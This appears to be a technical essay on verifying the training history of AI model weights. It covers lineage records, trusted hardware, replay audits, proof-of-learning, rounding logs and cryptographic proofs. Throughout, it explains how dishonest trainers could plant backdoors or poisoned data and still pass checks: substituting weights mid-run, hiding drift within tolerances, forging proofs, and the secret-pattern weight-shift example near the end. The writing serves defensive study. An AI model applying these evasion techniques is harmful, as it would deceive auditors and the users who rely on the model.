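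### A lineage record for one fine-tune

A lineage record names the inputs as well as the output. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record should cover, including the data, the code, the software environment, the settings and the hardware, and proposes signing it as a set of in-toto attestations. Suppose a company called Acme fine-tunes a public model to answer questions about tax. In SLSA's format, the provenance could look like this (all the values are invented):

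| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| subject | acme-tax.safetensors, digest 3f0a |
| buildType | Fine-tuning job, version 2 |
| externalParameters | Base model "base-7b", dataset "tax-questions", learning rate 0.0002, seed 42 |
| internalParameters | GPU type and driver version, which the platform chose |
| resolvedDependencies | Base model, digest 91c4; dataset, digest e07d; training code, commit 5ab2; container image, digest c6f8 |
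| builder.id | The training service that ran the job |

A downloader who has this record and the base developer's signed manifest can sort files by their digests:

| Digest of the downloaded weights | What the file is |
|---|---|
| 91c4 | The base model, exactly as its developer released it |
| 3f0a | The fine-tune that Acme disclosed |
| d7e2 | Unknown. It could be a converted copy, an undisclosed fine-tune or a malicious edit |

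The second row depends on whether the record is true. If Acme ran the job on its own machines, it could have trained on 200 extra examples and left them out of the record. It may not even have to break SLSA's rules, which don't require a complete list of dependencies. A training script that downloads more text while it runs can produce a valid record that omits that text.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, try to prevent this by having a platform train the model instead of the developer. The platform accepts a dataset, a model and some settings, runs the training, and signs the digests of all inputs and outputs. Developers can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record. In tests, the platform detected every unauthorized change to the files and added almost no time to the training. This approach is less flexible, though, because the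 prototype offers only TensorFlow programs for classification and regression, and so can't fine-tune a chatbot. Someone could still upload a poisoned dataset, and the platform would record its digest accurately. Users also have to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

AIBoMGen produces an AI bill of materials, a standardized list of a model's components. Governments have begun to encourage these lists, and in May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for them, including digests, model lineage and the provenance of datasets, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency expects the list of elements to change as AI develops (ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026)). The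 contents of a bill of materials still have to be checked, and *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that existing formats offer limited guarantees that users often can't verify.

If a file has no record, researchers can sometimes test whether it descends from a known model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test in which a trusted authority examines both models with a set of probe questions. The test can support or refute a claim that one model is a fine-tune of the other, but it isn't designed to reconstruct how the original was made. It also seems unlikely to reveal a few extra training examples, even ones that plant a hidden backdoor, because the resulting model would still be a fine-tune of the same base.

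### Training inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can replace the neutral platform. The processor signs a report of the software that ran, as it does when Kettle compiles a program. Here it signs the report together with the digests of the base model, the data and the finished weights. Nobody has to repeat the run, and the developer can keep the data private.

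Vandendriessche and colleagues summarize three systems of this kind. Atlas uses Intel's protected virtual machines and records each training step in a transparency log. Laminator produces signed cards that state properties of a model, such as how it was trained and how well it performs. AICert instead uses a security chip that records what software a computer loaded at startup. It supports fine-tuning inside one fixed container.

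Large models also need protected GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 offers this protection, but Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, note that it slows training. They also warn that users lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then sign reports of training that never happened. *OVIG* (2026) cites newer research showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to the machine that hosts them.

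These attacks are a bigger worry for weights than for ordinary cloud builds. Someone who rents a protected machine mainly fears its operator, who could lose its reputation and other customers if caught. A company that trains its own models may own the machines, so the suspected attacker would have physical access to the hardware and as much time as it needs.

A dishonest publisher may not have to attack the hardware. They can put malicious examples in the dataset, and the processor will still sign a correct digest of it. They can also plant a backdoor in a model before the protected run, then start the run from those weights. The record will contain the digest of the starting weights, so a user who checks it can notice that it doesn't match any known model.

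### Committing to a run and replaying parts of it

Replay gives outsiders evidence without special hardware. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays a service to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion parameters on its own material. The service might add examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor, or save money by training for less time than it promised. The start-up can't afford to repeat the job, but somebody could repeat a random part of it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe such an audit in roughly these steps:

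1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting weights, data, code and settings, and publish their digests.
2. The trainer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. It has to include the state of the optimizer and the random number generator and the position in the data, since the next step depends on all of them.
3. After training, the trainer seals the run by publishing a single digest that covers all the records. A Merkle tree does this by hashing the digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one is left.
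4. Only then does anybody draw the segments to check. A public source of random numbers can supply the draw, so that neither side controls it.
5. The trainer hands over the checkpoint and data for each chosen segment. The auditor reruns the segment and compares the result with the sealed digest.

The auditor should draw the segments to check only after training is finished and the trainer can no longer edit the records. A trainer who knew the selection in advance could cheat in the other segments, and one who could still edit the records after the draw could hide cheating in the selected ones.

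Suppose the run has N segments, the trainer altered k of them, and the auditor checks s at random. The chance of finding at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The fraction is the chance that all s checks land on honest segments. For a run of 1,000 segments:

| Altered segments | Segments checked | Chance of finding at least one |
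|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 65% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 205 | 90% |
| 1 | 900 | 90% |

The troubling rows are those with one altered segment, because one can be enough to insert a backdoor. A trainer can swap in backdoored weights during segment 600 and train correctly from there. Every later segment will match when an auditor reruns it, because the rerun also starts from the altered weights. Xia and colleagues make this point about any method that checks one step at a time.

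Auditors can catch some weight substitutions by first rerunning the segments with the largest changes between checkpoints, since swapping in different weights all at once usually makes an unusually large change. A trainer can avoid this by spreading the change over ten segments, but random checks then have a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one of them. Combining the two checks works only if the auditor rejects any mismatch, however small.

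Exact replay needs a deterministic training system such as Open-1B's. Open-1B's checkpoints divide its training run into about 810 segments, and rerunning a tenth of them should cost roughly $6,400. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check some steps and together cover the whole run. Coordination would help, because ten people who each rerun a different tenth of the segments will find any altered one, whereas ten who each pick a tenth at random have about a 35 percent chance of missing a given one.

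### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, the first well-known replay scheme for AI training, in 2021. The trainer saves intermediate weights and records which examples went into each step. A verifier then reruns some of the steps, starting with those that changed the weights most. Because rerunning a step on a different GPU gives slightly different numbers, the verifier accepts any result that is close enough to the trainer's.

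Srivastava and colleagues cite three later papers showing that trainers can forge these proofs or pass the check without having trained correctly. Much of the problem comes from the verifier's margin for error. Each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the errors it allows can add up. If the verifier accepts a difference of up to 0.001 in a weight, a trainer who pushes that weight 0.0009 too far in every segment passes every check, and after 1,000 segments the weight may be off by as much as 0.9. According to Xia and colleagues, such gradual, hidden shifts are possible whenever a verifier accepts results within a tolerance.

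A verifier that checks the largest updates first can miss dishonest ones if the trainer keeps them small. The scheme also takes a lot of storage. Saving the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes 2.78 GB per step.

In proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, a verifier looks for traces that the data left in the model. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can test a series of checkpoints to see whether this effect follows the claimed order of the data. The method resists several of the attacks on proof-of-learning, but it relies on models always memorizing in this way, which Srivastava and colleagues doubt.

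The method is also much better at confirming that the declared data was used than at showing that no other data was. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that it rarely detects added data, because a model can show the right traces for every declared example and still have learned from undeclared ones. Donaghy and colleagues raise the same objection to both methods, since a handful of examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Added data is the most important case for a downloader worried about tampering.

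### Following the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues removed the margin for error by having the trainer help the auditor reproduce the same bits. Both train in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. The differences between GPUs first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

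The auditor can't copy every decision, however. Rounding to one decimal place shows why:

| Trainer's GPU | Auditor's GPU | Log entry | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2501, which rounds up to 0.3 | 0.2499, which would round down to 0.2 | Up | 0.3 |
| 0.2999, which rounds up to 0.3 | 0.3001, which rounds down to 0.3 | Ignore | 0.3 |

In the second row, an auditor who copied "up" would get 0.4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the number is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise tells the auditor to round as usual.

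The researchers tested two models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of GPUs. When they used rounding without the log, their weights diverged.

The method increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. The logs were a larger burden, taking up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50 after compression. At that rate, the full ResNet-50 run of 100 passes through the data would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs for a model whose weights take up less than 100 MB. An auditor of ResNet-50 needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million log entries in each step, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will be needed.

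In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, but only if a client suspects something. One honest auditor is enough to expose a dishonest trainer. If the trainer's and auditor's final digests differ, the two compare their Merkle trees from the top down and follow the branch where they differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons lead to the first segment where the two runs diverged, and a judge needs to rerun only that segment to settle the dispute.

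The log gives the trainer a little room to cheat. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the n numbers where the auditor will follow the log, and choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. With 25 such numbers in a single step, there are more than 33 million models to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that all of these models come from the correct data and settings, so the trainer can't use this freedom to insert an arbitrary backdoor. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it, and they call for more research.

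### Replay since 2024

Newer systems have made rounding logs less necessary. If a developer trains with CertiSum or with Open-1B's arithmetic, an auditor can use another manufacturer's hardware without a log. *Hawkeye* (2026), by Srivastava, Boneh and two colleagues, reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This would be far too slow for a whole training run, but it could help an auditor without the original type of GPU settle a disputed calculation.

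Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training took 13 to 50 percent longer than ordinary training, mostly because of the deterministic arithmetic. Computing and storing the digests added less than 1 percent.

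In one test, they tampered with a 100-step training run in three places, reporting a false loss at step 19, reporting a false update size at step 35, and skipping the update at step 51. An auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven, and stopped at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update size of zero but the rerun gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

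Xia and colleagues also tested whether auditors can do better than chance by concentrating on steps that look unusual, judging by the loss and the size of the update. It depends on the kind of cheating. They calculated how many of 100 steps an auditor has to draw for a 90 percent chance of selecting an altered one, then timed audits of that size:

| Tampering | Steps drawn at random | Steps drawn with guidance | Effect on audit time |
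|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

None of the skipped updates was among the 15 steps that looked most unusual, so the guided auditor's checks of those steps found nothing. That left 31 checks, drawn at random from the remaining steps. The researchers also knew where the tampering was when they calculated these numbers, which a real auditor wouldn't. A dishonest trainer who has read the paper would presumably choose tampering that doesn't stand out. Purely random checks take longer to find tampering that does stand out, but nobody can influence which steps are checked.

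Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, moves the replay onto the trainer's computer. While the model trains, a second program records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and occasionally reruns a step. Outsiders later check only the signed record, which takes little computation. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

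The fingerprint consists of a few weighted sums, which the program can compute much faster than a digest of all the weights. For a model with three weights, a, b and c, the sums could be a + b + c and a + 2b + 3c. Changing only one or two of the weights always changes at least one sum, so an edit that leaves both sums the same has to change all three weights, for example by +1, −2 and +1. In real models, too, an edit has to change many weights to escape the fingerprint, and Liu and Sharma argue that this makes the occasional rerun more likely to catch it.

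The weak point is the program that signs the record, because it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to hide how it works, and assume that the trainer can't copy or imitate it. A dishonest trainer can study the program for as long as they like, so this is less secure than a random check by an outsider. It may be good enough for its intended use, a public leaderboard where researchers show that they didn't train on the test questions.

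### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to trust an auditor, a chip maker or an obfuscated program. The trainer expresses each training step as equations and produces a short proof that the recorded numbers satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and if it is zero-knowledge, they learn nothing about the weights or the data except that the calculation was correct.

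Producing the proof is the expensive part. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with two such systems:

| Task | Cryptographic proof | Rounding logs |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds | 7 seconds |
| One step of a 10-million-parameter image classifier, with 16 images | 22 minutes | 6 seconds |

Proofs have become much faster since then. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but still consider such methods too slow to be practical. Open-1B is 160 times that size and took 80,957 updates to train. If the time per update grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving the whole run could take up to 150 days. This estimate ignores any difference in the amount of text per update.

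The full-training demonstrations that these researchers use for comparison involve models of about 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Work on large language models has concentrated on fine-tuning. VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both produce proofs for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that updates far fewer parameters. *OVIG*, from June 2026, still describes proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

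A proof covers only the equations written into it. If they leave out the digest of the base model, for instance, a trainer could substitute a different model. A proof also doesn't show that the data was harmless. For this reason, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* treats provenance as a complement to the proof. Provenance establishes which datasets the trainer was allowed to use, and the proof establishes which batches they used. Secrecy makes poisoned data harder to find, because a publisher can prove that they trained correctly on a dataset without letting outsiders read it.

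### Why a tolerance is riskier for weights than for packages

Exact replay is demanding, so a verifier might instead accept weights that are nearly the same. *OVIG* does this with gradients, accepting differences within the range measured between honest runs. Debian would reject such a comparison, but the normalizers for Python and Java packages also accept files that differ, and that seems reasonably safe there.

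A package normalizer ignores specific details for a specific reason. If a rule deletes the name of the build tool, for example, a reviewer can read that rule and object. Model weights have no parts that can be ignored in this way, because every number is used in the calculation and nobody can identify which digits don't matter.

Small changes to a model's weights can also cause a large change in its behavior. For example, a model might multiply each of 10,000 inputs, either +1 or −1, by its own weight and add up the results. An attacker could pick a secret pattern of inputs, then raise each weight by 0.001 where the pattern has +1 and lower it by 0.001 where the pattern has −1. For an ordinary input, about half the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.1. For the secret pattern, every change raises the total, which moves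 by 10. A verifier who allows a difference of 0.001 per weight would accept this model. Ordinary tests would probably miss the change too, since they are unlikely to include the pattern.

A real language model is far more complicated than one sum, but it has billions of weights instead of 10,000, which gives an attacker more room. Variation between honest runs can also be large compared with the effect of training. Zhu and colleagues found that switching between the inference and training programs could change a token's probability almost as much as a training update did, though they measured probabilities rather than weights, and only in reinforcement learning. Still, a tolerance wide enough to accept that much noise would often accept an entire update, including one that the trainer made using malicious examples.

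Tolerances let errors through even when nobody is attacking. Rhyner and colleagues note that programmers test new GPU kernels by checking that their output is close to a reference, and cite research suggesting that many incorrect kernels could pass. An attacker can do more damage than an accidental bug by measuring the tolerance first and designing a change that fits within it.

A loose comparison can still catch a service that skipped half the training or used a smaller model than the customer paid for, because either leaves large differences. It is a poor defense against someone trying to hide a small difference.
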